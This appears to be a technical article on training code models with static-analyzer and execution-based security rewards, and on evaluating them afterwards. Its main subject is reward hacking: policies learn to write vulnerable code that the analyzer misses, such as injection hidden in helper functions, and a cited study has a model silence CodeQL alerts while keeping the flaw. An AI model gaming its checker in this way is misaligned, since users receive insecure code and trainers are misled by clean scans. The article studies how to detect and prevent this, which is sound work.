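Wu and colleagues also report precision and true positive rates, which can be used to estimate Youden's index. The estimates below assume that half of the programs in each dataset are vulnerable. This is a likely proportion, because such datasets usually pair vulnerable code with a fixed version.

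| Dataset | Precision | True positive rate | Estimated false positive rate | Estimated Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 50% | 81% | 80% | 0.01 |
| SVEN | 58% | 84% | 61% | 0.23 |
| ProSec | 57% | 89% | 68% | 0.21 |
| R2Vul | 73% | 71% | 27% | 0.44 |

On PrimeVul, which contains C and C++ code from real projects, the verdicts carry almost no information. The model does best on R2Vul, but Wu and colleagues also trained it on R2Vul data. The average index is 0.22, about the same as for CodeQL and Semgrep on GPT-4o's programs, although the two sets of programs are too different for a direct comparison.

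The reward model also has an advantage over a general analyzer in these tests because its prompt names the weakness to look for. Without that information, its average F1 score falls to 64.0, below the score for flagging everything. Every SecCoderX training prompt comes with a target weakness, but a trainer using ordinary coding prompts would not have this information.

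## What the trained model learns to avoid and what it keeps

Training on a static analyzer's verdicts makes the model write less code that the analyzer flags. The model instead writes more code that the analyzer passes, some of which is vulnerable. The flag rate can therefore fall much further than the share of vulnerable code.

### Three ways to write one query

Suppose a policy knows three ways to look up a user in `show_user`, and all three pass every functional test:

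```python
# Direct f-string: injectable, flagged
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")

# Helper function: injectable, not flagged
user = find_user(cur, name)

# Parameterized query: safe, not flagged
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

The helper `find_user` builds its query with the same f-string. The analyzer in this example follows untrusted input within one function only, as Semgrep's free edition does, so it doesn't follow `name` into the helper. Before training, the policy uses the direct f-string in 60% of its programs, the helper in 30% and the parameterized query in 10%. The analyzer passes the programs that use the helper or the parameterized query, which are 40% of the total. The programs that use the direct f-string or the helper are vulnerable, and they make up 90% of the total.

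Trainers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model, the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. As Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains, the best possible policy under this objective is

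$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The helper and the parameterized query both earn a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies both of their starting probabilities by the same factor. Their ratio stays at 3 to 1 for every value of β:

| Penalty weight β | Direct f-string | Helper | Parameterized | Passes the analyzer | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 90% |
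| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 64% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 62% | 21% | 83% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 74% | 25% | 99% | 75% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 100% | 75% |

In the limit, the policy's output distribution is the starting model's with every flagged program removed. A trainer who graded the policy's programs with the same analyzer would find no vulnerabilities, even though three quarters of the programs are vulnerable to injection.

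Real training may not keep the 3 to 1 ratio. Without the penalty, every policy that always passes gets the same score, whether it writes only helpers or only parameterized queries. A small penalty barely changes that. At β = 0.001, a policy that writes only the helper version scores 0.0003 below the best possible, and one that writes only parameterized queries scores 0.0014 below. Dymetman argues that real models, which cannot match the ideal distribution exactly, tend to collapse onto a few passing answers as the penalty shrinks.

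The collapse can favor the vulnerable form because it is more common at the start. Each time the policy samples a passing program, the update reinforces it, and at first the policy samples the helper three times as often as the parameterized query. In the simplest model, the policy has one adjustable score for each form and no penalty. The share of parameterized queries rises from 10% to about 12%, then falls to 4% by the time the analyzer passes 99% of the programs. The other 96% are vulnerable, a larger share than before training. In a neural network, an update to one form also changes the others, so the drift could be weaker or go the other way.

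A policy is more likely to find vulnerable code that the analyzer doesn't flag when that code is close to what it already writes. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) tested whether a language model could remove CodeQL's alerts with ordinary-looking edits that kept the flaw. The model succeeded for 26.2% of 172 real vulnerabilities when it had seen the alert, and for none when it had not. Because the model was instructed to keep the flaw, the figure does not predict how often this would happen in training. But a reward for clean scans also selects edits by their effect on the alert, so it probably pushes a policy toward the same kinds of code.

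### Flagged patterns disappear

The drop in flagged code is the best-documented effect. With REAL's combined reward, the share of SafeSQL tasks on which the 3B model passed the detector rose from 46% to 100%. In the example Yao and colleagues published, the model replaced the flagged code with a parameterized query, which is the right repair.

Other replacements are less useful. Lunghi and colleagues studied them by giving a model analyzer findings while it wrote, without training it. In their two new methods, Semgrep checked the unfinished program after each line. If it raised an alert, the software deleted the flagged code and added the finding to the prompt or a code comment, and the model continued from there. The study also included older methods that repair a finished program.

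On RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and had no findings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The benchmark's separate security judge showed a significant gain in only 2 of them. One reason is that the judge had already rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs safe, so removing their findings could not make them safer. Other programs lost the finding but kept a vulnerability, or stopped working.

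The results also differed by rule. Rules with a local fix, such as replacing one XML parser with a safer one, helped most. When the fix required restructuring the program, the two Qwen2.5 models often broke the program. A policy in training would probably learn the local fixes first, because it has to produce a working repair by chance before the reward can reinforce that repair.

### Uncovered weaknesses stay, and can grow

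A weakness that no rule covers does not affect the security score. This often happens when the flaw is an omission. *SPLASH* (2026), which presents a method for finding insecure generated code, notes that missing input validation or authorization guards often leave no pattern for a rule to match.

The functional score can then determine whether the weakness becomes more common. For example, `show_invoice` lets any customer read any invoice. Suppose half of its tests request an invoice without setting up a customer who owns it. A version that checks ownership fails those tests and scores 0.75 when function and security have equal weights, while the version without the check scores 1. With a penalty weight of 0.2, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of leaving out the check by e<sup>1.25</sup>, or about 3.5. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the optimal model almost never includes the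 check.

Yao and colleagues trained models with a reward based only on functional tests, ignoring security. The share of SafeSQL tasks on which the policy passed the detector fell from 54% to 5% at 0.5B and from 46% to 8% at 3B. The fall at 7B was even larger. On SecCodePLT+, the share fell from 36% to 14% at 0.5B, but only from 34% to 28% at 3B. The size of the effect therefore depends on whether writing insecure code is also an easy way to pass the tests, as it seems to be for SQL queries.

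The policies in that experiment had no security score, so applying the result to analyzer rewards is an inference. A policy that learns to write parameterized queries might also become more careful about weaknesses that no analyzer rule covers. The published results for REAL are totals over all weaknesses, so they can't show whether this happens. A trainer could find out by leaving one rule out of the reward and then testing the trained model for the weakness that rule detects.

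### Safe code that the analyzer flags

A policy trained on false positives learns to avoid secure code. Bandit's *B603*, for example, flags calls to Python's `subprocess` module that start another program without using a shell. According to its documentation, such calls are not vulnerable to shell injection, and the flagged example there is a constant command, `['/bin/ls', '-l']`. Bandit rates the finding low severity and high confidence.

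The effect on training depends on which findings count:

- If every finding counts, the call without a shell earns 0. So does the riskier call with a shell, which B602 flags, and the policy has no reason to prefer the safer one.
- If only findings of medium severity or higher count, B603 has no effect.
- If only high-confidence findings count, B603 still lowers the reward, but the SQL injection in `show_user` does not, because its finding has medium confidence.

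With the first setting, the policy can earn the security reward by no longer writing code that starts other programs. That is an improvement when the code lists a folder with Python's own functions instead of `ls`, but some tasks require another program.

A severity threshold does not remove every such case. A report by the Bandit user pindge, *not distinguishing sql statement with mixed stringbased query construction and sanitised parameterised*, describes a medium-severity finding on a query that inserted a table name with an f-string but passed the value separately. If the programmer chose the table name, the query is safe. A binary reward still gives it 0, the same as a query that inserts both the name and the value as text. The policy therefore gains no reward from passing the value safely unless it also changes how it handles the table name. It could write a separate constant query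 for each table, which is safe but repetitive.

These effects on a policy are predictions from the rules. The closest training result comes from arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which a model stopped using a correct notation that the checker rejected. Lunghi and colleagues measured a similar response during code generation. On BaxBench, the task requires a server to listen on 0.0.0.0, which a Semgrep rule flags. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt had told them to put the task first.

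For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, adding findings to the prompt cut the share of applications that Semgrep flagged from 34.1% to 3.6%, and the share that an exploit broke from 32.1% to 22.2%. The share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that were both working and safe fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Neither the tests nor the exploits could reach many of the servers, which partly explains the drop in working applications and makes the drop in successful exploits weaker evidence of better security. In training, functional tests would penalize this response to the findings, but a security prompt without tests would not.

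A model can take advantage of different analyzer errors depending on what it is rewarded for. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes training attackers and defenders of code against each other, with rewards based on exploits that run. Its audit of 600 code changes compared the exploit results with a static analyzer's verdicts. The two agreed on 390 vulnerable changes and 156 clean ones. The analyzer also flagged 35 changes for which no exploit worked, and passed 19 that were exploitable. If the analyzer's verdicts set the reward, an attacker rewarded for creating vulnerabilities could earn it without a working exploit, as in the 35 changes, and a policy rewarded for clean code could earn it for exploitable code, as in the 19.

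### A reward based on running the code

An attack that runs can distinguish the helper version from the parameterized query, even though the analyzer passes both. FALCON, the system by Le and colleagues, provides such a signal in three steps:

1. A language model, the attacker, writes probes. A probe is a script that calls the program with hostile input or in a hostile setting, such as a folder with a planted secret. It does not specify the correct result.
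2. FALCON checks that each probe tests the program itself. It rejects a probe that replaces the function under attack or carries out the dangerous operation on its own. After the run, it uses the recorded call history to confirm that the program caused the suspicious event.
3. A verifier examines the trace, a record of what the program did, including its output, errors and side effects. It looks for crashes and applies 21 fixed detectors, each of which needs positive evidence of a violation.

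For `show_user`, a probe could send a name containing a recognizable marker. The SQL injection detector looks for the marker in the query text that reaches the database library. Both injectable versions put it there, however many functions it passes through first. The parameterized query sends the marker as a separate value.

Other detectors cover weaknesses that are hard to see in source code. The authorization detector reports a violation if the program gives a marked, protected resource to a user the task does not authorize. It can detect this only if the task states who may have access and a probe tries the forbidden request.

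Judging a trace is also easier than judging source code, since the verifier only has to decide whether one observed run broke a security requirement. On CWEval, GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict 88% of the time from traces and 61% from source code. FALCON can use a language model to judge traces that its fixed rules leave undecided, but the reinforcement learning reward uses only the fixed rules.

FALCON's main limitation is that it detects a vulnerability only if a probe triggers it. In tests with GPT-5.4 attacking code it had generated, the share of CWEval tasks with at least one successful attack rose from 20% with one probe to 40% with 10 to 20 probes. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the attacker, the share leveled off at 17%.

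For reinforcement learning, the attacker was an even smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which wrote a fixed set of probes for each task after reading the starting model's solutions. If the policy later introduced a new kind of flaw, there might be no probe for it, and the program would get the full security score.

### Six rewards on the same tasks

Le and colleagues compared six security rewards by training Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and 7B with GRPO on SecCodePLT+, using three random seeds for each reward. The security reward and functional tests each made up half of the total reward, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.001.

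Three of the rewards used one source each: REAL's detector, FALCON, or SecCodePRM (a language model trained to score the security of code). The other three each averaged scores from two of these sources. The table shows the share of the 164 held-out tasks for which the policy's program passed both the functional tests and the benchmark's safety tests. None of the rewards used the held-out tests.

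| Security reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL's detector | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| REAL's detector and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |
| FALCON and REAL's detector | 57.25% | 70.87% |

FALCON alone scored 10.5 percentage points higher than REAL's detector at 3B and 11.6 points higher at 7B. All six policies increased their own training reward, so the difference was in how much of that increase carried over to the held-out tests.

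At 3B parameters, the rewards from REAL's detector and from SecCodePRM kept rising while the held-out scores eventually fell. Le and colleagues interpret this as overoptimization, in which a policy raises an imperfect score at the expense of what the score should measure. The simple model of the three queries shows the same pattern: the safe form becomes more common at first, then less common, while the reward keeps rising. But the held-out score combines function and security, so the decline could also come from programs that stopped working. Separate curves for function and security would show the source of the decline.

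Averaging the two rewards that come from reading source code did not help at either size. If both sources pass the same vulnerable form, their average gives it the full reward. Adding FALCON to either one helped. In the three-query example, the average of the analyzer and a perfect execution signal is 0 for the direct f-string, 0.5 for the helper and 1 for the parameterized query. At a penalty weight of 0.2, this average reduces the vulnerable share to 22%, from 75% with the analyzer alone.

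In the example, the execution signal alone would reduce it to 6%, because that signal catches both injectable forms and the analyzer only weakens the distinction. The analyzer can help when the probes miss something, because a detector can follow a path through the program that no probe has taken. This may be why adding REAL's detector to FALCON raised the score by 8 points at 3B. At 7B, the same addition raised the score by 2.2 points, or fewer than four of the 164 tasks, so the gain may be due to chance.

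An experiment by Yao and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion, but they used REAL's detector both as a reward and to grade security, which favored the policy trained with it. On SecCodePLT+, that 7B policy met both the functional and security criteria on 62% of tasks, compared with 32% for the policy trained with a reward based on the datasets' safety tests. Le and colleagues graded with executable tests, which are closer to FALCON's kind of evidence, although FALCON never used those tests.

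The grader does not explain all of Yao and colleagues' results, because the policy trained with the detector also passed more of the functional tests (76% versus 63%), which don't involve the detector. A reward based on execution is therefore not automatically better. Its usefulness depends on how many vulnerabilities the tests or probes trigger, and a small fixed set of safety tests may trigger few.

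### CodeQL in a repair loop

The low scores for REAL's detector may not generalize to other analyzer signals. Le and colleagues also compared four kinds of feedback in a repair loop, in which GPT-5.4-mini revised its programs for up to five rounds with its weights fixed. The model worked on the 119 tasks in CWEval and never saw their tests. The table compares the gain in each signal's own verdicts with the gain in programs that passed both the functional and security tests.

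| Feedback | Gain by its own verdict | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Language model judging the source code | 16.0 points | 0 points |
| Tests written by the attacker, with expected results | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

Training with CodeQL's verdicts as the reward produced 6 more clean programs by CodeQL's own count and 8 more by the hidden tests. CodeQL is a weak signal, as its high miss rate on CWEval would suggest, but its verdicts did not overstate the improvement. The language model's verdicts, by contrast, implied 19 more secure programs when the hidden tests showed no overall gain.

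The attacker's tests did worse because the attacker has to both think of an attack and predict how a correct program should respond, and both are difficult. A wrong prediction can lead the model to change correct code. On the Go tasks, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests fell from 47% to 32%. FALCON's probes don't involve predicting the correct response.

The results also differed by language, which the totals don't show. With the language model's feedback, the score rose from 64% to 88% in Python but fell from 67% to 48% in C++. CodeQL's feedback raised the score from 64% to 76% in Python and left it unchanged at 65% in C. Each language has only 19 to 31 tasks, so a single task changes its score by three to five points.

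Some of CodeQL's gain may come from giving the model another chance to revise its program. In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced working, safe programs for 52.5% of the RiskyPy tasks with neither self-criticism nor analyzer findings, 63.5% after criticizing its own code without an analyzer, and 64.4% with analyzer findings in the prompt. The repair-loop comparison has no self-criticism control, although two of its other signals also gave the model chances to revise and produced no gain.

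A repair loop also optimizes against a signal less than training does. It revises a program at most four times, usually in response to a specific finding, while GRPO reinforces whatever passes, over hundreds of updates. CodeQL could therefore be harmless as feedback and still reward the wrong programs in training. Le and colleagues did not train a policy on CodeQL's verdicts, so their results don't show whether this happens.

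### What to log during training

The total reward cannot show whether a policy is learning repairs or moving to unflagged vulnerabilities. Three other records can:

| Record | How to collect it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Findings for each rule | Count them per 1,000 valid programs, on a fixed set of prompts | A rule stops firing, but security tests for its weakness do not improve |
| Constructs the policy uses | Count calls, imports and placeholders in the syntax trees | A safe construct disappears, or an unfamiliar helper becomes common |
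| Held-out scores for each weakness | Run functional and security tests that are not part of the reward | A score falls while the training reward rises |

The prompts have to stay the same because changing the mix of tasks also changes how often each rule fires. Invalid programs need a separate count because an analyzer usually finds nothing in a program it can't parse.

If the record of constructs shows that calls to `subprocess` have disappeared, the policy may have found a better way to do the task, or B603 may have driven it away from a safe one. Reading 20 programs from before and after the change will often show which. Checks that no rule covers, such as verifying who owns an invoice, also belong in the record because they can disappear without affecting any finding.

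Lunghi and colleagues used a set of labels that a trainer can adapt. They compared each program with the model's original answer to the same task and labeled the outcome for every rule that had fired:

- Solved: the rule no longer fires, and a working but insecure program has become secure.
- Silenced: the rule no longer fires and the program works, but it is still insecure.
- Broke: the original program worked and the new one does not.
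- Did nothing: the rule still fires, or the original program was already secure.
- Already broken: the original program did not work.

The trainer can use these labels during training by saving the starting model's answers to a few hundred prompts and having the policy answer the same prompts every 50 steps. In the three-query example, as the penalty weight approaches zero, 75% of the direct f-strings would be silenced and 25% solved, but they would both count as successes in the flag rate. The labels depend on the security of the whole program, so a real repair can be labeled "silenced" because of an unrelated vulnerability. This makes the count of silenced findings an upper limit on the true number, and a sample of them is worth reading.

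Scoring individual weaknesses requires more tasks than most benchmarks have. If the 164 test tasks of SecCodePLT+ were spread evenly over REAL's 18 weaknesses, each weakness would have about nine tasks, and one task would change its score by 11 points.

If the held-out score starts to fall, as it did at 3B, the trainer can stop and return to an earlier version of the policy. Choosing the version with the best score makes that score a slight overestimate, so the final evaluation needs tasks that weren't used to choose it.

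## Testing the trained model with evidence the analyzer did not supply

The analyzer that supplied the reward will usually report an improvement, because training favored programs that it passes. In the example with three ways to write one query, all of the trained policy's programs could pass the scan while three quarters of them were still vulnerable to injection.

The analyzer's miss rate changes during training, so the trainer cannot reliably correct for it using the rate measured at the start. If the analyzer initially caught a third of vulnerable programs, the trainer could multiply the number of flagged programs by three to estimate the true number. But once the policy stops writing the forms that the analyzer flags, this estimate is zero, however many vulnerable programs remain. The trainer therefore needs a held-out security test, which is an executable test that no part of the reward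 has used.

### REAL's detector as reward and grader

The problem affects Yao and colleagues' comparison of two security rewards for training REAL, their detector and each task's safety unit tests. The joint score in the table is the share of tasks on which a program passes both the functional tests and the detector, so the policy trained with the detector was also scored with it.

| Dataset and model size | Passes functional tests: safety-test reward | Passes functional tests: detector reward | Joint score: safety-test reward | Joint score: detector reward |
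|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5B | 46% | 59% | 13% | 40% |
| SecCodePLT+, 3B | 65% | 74% | 24% | 60% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7B | 63% | 76% | 32% | 62% |
| SafeSQL, 0.5B | 46% | 76% | 39% | 69% |
| SafeSQL, 3B | 82% | 85% | 74% | 85% |
| SafeSQL, 7B | 85% | 86% | 76% | 86% |

The functional results don't depend on the detector, and the policy trained with it did better in all six cases. But this advantage explains only a small part of the difference in joint scores. On SecCodePLT+ at 7B, half of the working programs from the policy trained with safety tests passed the detector. If that policy had written working programs for 76% of the tasks, as the detector-trained policy did, its joint score would have been about 38%, and the remaining 24-point gap depends entirely on the detector's verdicts.

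The experiment therefore shows that a policy trained with the detector can learn to satisfy it on new tasks while writing at least as many working programs as a policy trained with safety tests. It does not show which policy writes safer code. Yao and colleagues could have tested that by running the safety tests on both policies' programs, though this would have favored the policy trained with those tests. A third source of evidence, such as new attacks, would have been fairer.

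Held-out tests provide some support for the detector. When Le and colleagues combined it with FALCON's execution-based reward, the resulting policies scored higher on tests of function and security than policies trained with FALCON alone, although the gain at 7B parameters was small.

The detector and the safety tests agree better on SQL injection than on other weaknesses. Training with safety tests raised the share of the 3B policy's programs that passed the detector from 46% to 88% on SafeSQL, but only from 34% to 46% on SecCodePLT+. Either the SecCodePLT+ safety tests miss vulnerabilities that the detector finds, or the detector flags safe code. Someone would have to read the programs on which they disagree to find out which.

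### ProSec under an analyzer and under tests

ProSec's preference pairs came from Meta's Insecure Code Detector, which also grades code on the CyberSecEval benchmark. Wu and colleagues tested ProSec on that benchmark and on CWEval, which runs the generated programs. In the table, the CWEval joint score gives credit only to safe programs, in proportion to the functional tests each one passes. The last column divides that score by the functional score to give the share of working code that is safe.

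| Model | CyberSecEval, safe | CWEval, safe | CWEval, functional | CWEval, joint | Safe share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5% | 23.5% | 42.5% | 19.0% | 45% |
| With ProSec | 77.0% | 16.0% | 27.4% | 13.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4% | 32.8% | 59.1% | 30.4% | 51% |
| With ProSec | 71.7% | 14.6% | 24.4% | 11.8% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% | 33.6% | 60.2% | 32.9% | 55% |
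| With ProSec | 69.3% | 27.4% | 48.6% | 25.0% | 51% |

For all three models, safety rose on the benchmark that an analyzer grades and fell on the one that runs the code. The largest change was in how much of the code worked. The safe share of working code, shown in the last column, rose by five points for CodeLlama and fell by three or four for the Qwen models, which does not support the conclusion that ProSec made the models' code more vulnerable.

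Broken code lowers the CWEval safety score because a program that crashes usually fails the security test too. For the untrained 7B model, the safety score is 33.6% and the joint score 32.9%, so nearly every program that counted as safe also worked. An analyzer, by contrast, can pass a program that does nothing useful. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so Wu and colleagues had the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash rate how well each program did its task. By its ratings, ProSec cut the 7B model's functional score on that benchmark from 54% to 26%. The share of working programs that were safe rose by about four points, half the eight-point gain in the headline score.

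These figures have several other limitations:

- Wu and colleagues were comparing ProSec with their own method, SecCoderX.
- ProSec's developers had not released a 7B Qwen model, so Wu and colleagues trained one themselves, on data that ProSec had prepared for CodeLlama. ProSec chooses its data partly by how the model being trained responds, so this version may be worse than one made with the right data.
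- CWEval is small. The fall at 7B amounts to about eight tasks, roughly one standard error. The fall at 3B is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it.
- The tasks on which a model's code still works after training may be easier than the rest, which would affect the last column.

Liu and colleagues, who were also comparing ProSec with their own system, got different results in a second re-evaluation. They applied ProSec to a 14B Qwen model with help from one of ProSec's developers. The score on CWEval's Python tasks rose from 48% to 56%, and the score on HumanEval+, an ordinary programming benchmark, rose slightly. In Wu and colleagues' 7B version, the HumanEval+ score had fallen from 80% to 60%, so the loss of function may come from how Wu and colleagues trained the smaller model. The CWEval improvement at 14B is also weak evidence, because it is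 a rise from 12 to 14 of 25 tasks.

### How much of an analyzer's "secure" code works

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, audited three earlier methods. None of them trains a model with an analyzer's verdicts as the reward, so the audit is evidence about grading with analyzers rather than about training with them:

- SVEN adds learned vectors in front of the prompt to steer the model toward secure code.
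- SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on vulnerabilities and their fixes.
- PromSec rewrites the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo and repeats this until an analyzer reports no weaknesses or the attempts run out. Of the three, it comes closest to optimizing against an analyzer.

The audit used CodeSecEval, a benchmark of Python tasks with unit tests that check function and security together. The table shows the results as shares of all expected answers, including any the model failed to write.

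| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL passes | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Bandit passes | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o judges secure | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Passes the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Does not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| CodeQL's share divided by the tests' share | 11.4 | 21.6 | 7.4 |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analyzers overstate security by 7 to 21 times, but this ratio compares CodeQL, which looks only for vulnerabilities, with unit tests that also require a working program. In one example, the task asked for a function with a certain name, and PromSec instead wrote a script that generated a strong encryption key. The code was secure, but it failed because the tests could not find the function.

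The published figures allow an estimate of how much of the ratio comes from code that does not run. For SafeCoder, 3.0% of the answers passed the tests, 33.4% ran but failed them, and 37.0% did not run correctly, so about 8% of the programs that ran passed the tests. CodeQL flagged 8.7% of all answers. If all the flagged answers ran, CodeQL passed 76% of the running programs, and if none did, it passed all of them. The ratio for running programs is therefore between 9 and 12, instead of 21.6. The same calculation gives 3.5 to 5.8 for SVEN and about 3 for PromSec.

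Requiring the code to run thus accounts for a factor of roughly two to three. The remaining ratio reflects functional errors as well as vulnerabilities, since a program that runs but returns the wrong answer also fails. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities CodeQL misses.

The audit's summary also states that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs do not work, but those percentages are shares of all expected answers. Of the answers that CodeQL passed, those that do not work make up at least 49% for SVEN and 43% for SafeCoder, compared with 46% and 37% of all expected answers. For PromSec, the figure is about 60% either way.

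To avoid relying on one tool, Tessa and colleagues propose a consensus rule that counts a program as secure and functional only if CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all pass it and it passes the unit tests. They report consensus rates of 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. Each rate exceeds the share of programs that passed the unit tests, which is impossible if the consensus required passing them. The unit-test results are therefore safer to use, and the ratios of 7 to 21 depend on them rather than on the consensus rates.

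A strict consensus includes every tool's false positives, even when the numbers are consistent, so a trainer also needs each tool's separate results to measure how much a model improved.

The audit's most useful finding for a trainer comes from a test in which the researchers reversed the security advice in code comments, for example by changing an instruction to validate inputs into one to disable validation. Someone who looked only at CodeQL would have concluded that the change did no harm, because PromSec's pass rate rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.4%. But the share of code that passed the unit tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%, and the share that did not run correctly rose from 60.0% to 70.8%.

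### PurpCode's evaluation

Liu and colleagues tested PurpCode with CodeGuru, which had supplied the security reward, and with other graders. CodeGuru graded conversations in which university teams had tried to make an earlier version misbehave. CodeQL graded the model's code on CodeLMSec, a benchmark designed to expose vulnerabilities in generated code. They also used CWEval's Python tasks, which they describe as graded by running the code and by CodeQL. They removed the benchmarks' programs from their training sources and checked the training prompts for overlap with the test sets.

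| Benchmark | Grader named in the paper | 14B, before and after | 32B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| University attacks | CodeGuru | 47.9% → 79.3% | 45.8% → 77.6% |
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% → 76.6% | 64.8% → 80.8% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% → 98.4% | 29.2% → 94.8% |
| CWEval, Python | Tests and CodeQL | 48.0% → 52.0% | 40.0% → 48.0% |

The result on the university attacks is the most circular, because the attackers were trying to make the model produce code that CodeGuru flags, and the model had been trained to avoid producing such code. It shows that the model still avoids code that CodeGuru flags when attacked, which is what the competition rewarded.

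For CyberSecEval, the overlap with the reward is less clear than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues say they replaced the benchmark's pattern matching with CodeGuru. But in a separate comparison on the same benchmark, CodeGuru flagged only 0.6% to 5.9% of the programs written by four other models, while those models' CyberSecEval scores imply that 28% to 36% of their answers were insecure. Wu and colleagues later tested the 14B model with the benchmark's own checker and got 76.5%, almost exactly the score in the table. Perhaps that checker supplied some or all of the original verdicts, which would make this result more independent of the reward than it appears.

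CodeLMSec shows by far the largest gain, and its grader did not supply the reward, which is good evidence that the model learned more than CodeGuru's rules. But CodeQL and CodeGuru both have rules for common mistakes such as weak hash functions, and a weakness that neither detects would not affect the score. A high score can also come from answers that contain little usable code. SafeCoder's version of the 14B model scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec but only 20.0% on CWEval, and it refused most of the harmless requests in one test. PurpCode has less of this problem, since it answered nearly all harmless coding requests with clean code and kept its scores on ordinary programming tests.

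On CWEval, which requires programs to both work and withstand attacks, the PurpCode models gained one task out of 25 at 14B and two at 32B. With so few tasks, the real improvement could be larger or there could be none. Wu and colleagues tested the 14B model on CWEval tasks in several languages and found that 34.5% of its programs were safe, compared with 44.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. That comparison does not measure the effect of PurpCode's training either, because PurpCode started from a general-purpose Qwen model, not the code-specialized one.

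The reward also does not account for the whole gain. Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on worked answers that explain security rules. For the 32B model, this fine-tuning alone raised the CodeLMSec score from 29.2% to 71.4%, almost two thirds of the total improvement. For the 14B model, it accounted for about a quarter.

### A test protocol

A trainer can combine these lessons in one evaluation. It starts with the coverage table made when choosing the analyzer, which shows the weaknesses that the reward could detect. The trainer then collects held-out tasks for both covered and uncovered weaknesses and has the untrained and trained models answer the same prompts with the same settings. The trainer should also include reworded versions of some prompts, since PromSec's results changed so much with the wording.

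Running a different analyzer is the easiest check to add. It should have rules for weaknesses that the training analyzer misses, because a tool with the same rules will mostly repeat the same verdicts. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), for example, supplements a CodeQL evaluation with a benchmark that uses both CodeQL and SonarQube. A flag rate that falls for one tool but not the other is a warning sign rather than a final measurement, as it is with occasional scans by a second analyzer during training.

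Executable tests provide the main evidence. Each task needs functional tests and at least one attack, which has to be tried first on programs known to be secure or insecure. CodeSecEval makes this easy by supplying an insecure and a secure solution for every task. The attack should succeed against the insecure solution and fail against the secure one. For `show_invoice`, the test would log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice. This test needs no analyzer rule, but its author has to decide who is allowed to see each invoice.

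Every answer then belongs in one of four groups: working and secure, working but vulnerable, broken, or no code. The invented results below, with 100 tasks per row, show why these groups should stay separate, and why covered and uncovered weaknesses should too.

| Tasks and model | Working and secure | Working but vulnerable | Broken | No code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, untrained | 35 | 45 | 18 | 2 |
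| Covered, trained | 60 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Uncovered, untrained | 35 | 45 | 18 | 2 |
| Uncovered, trained | 32 | 48 | 17 | 3 |

Over all 200 tasks, the number of working, secure programs (the joint score) rises from 70 to 92, and all of the gain comes from covered weaknesses. Dividing the joint score (first column) by the number of working programs gives the share of working programs that are secure. This share rises from 44% to 80% for covered weaknesses and falls to 40% for uncovered ones.

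Whether the small fall is real depends on how many tasks changed. Suppose 10 uncovered tasks went from failure to success on the joint score and 13 went the other way. The net change is −3, with a standard error of about 4.8 (the square root of 23), so chance could easily explain it. If 30 covered tasks improved and 5 got worse, the net change of 25 is more than four times its standard error of 5.9. Comparing the models task by task is more informative than comparing two percentages because it removes differences in difficulty between tasks.

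Someone also has to read a sample of programs, including some that passed every check. In the model-editing study, the researchers read 20 programs that CodeQL had flagged and 20 that it had passed. They agreed with CodeQL on 37 of the 40 and found one false positive and two missed vulnerabilities. From these counts, they report that CodeQL caught 90.5% of the vulnerable programs.

That rate holds only for a sample with equal numbers of flagged and passed programs. Suppose CodeQL flags 100 out of 1,000 programs in practice. If 95% of the flagged programs and 10% of the passed ones are vulnerable, as in the sample, then 95 flagged programs and 90 passed ones are vulnerable, and CodeQL catches only 51% of the vulnerable programs. The 10% figure is also very uncertain, since 2 out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 1% to 32%. After training, when the analyzer flags almost nothing,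 readers should therefore mostly review programs that passed. They should not know which model wrote which program.

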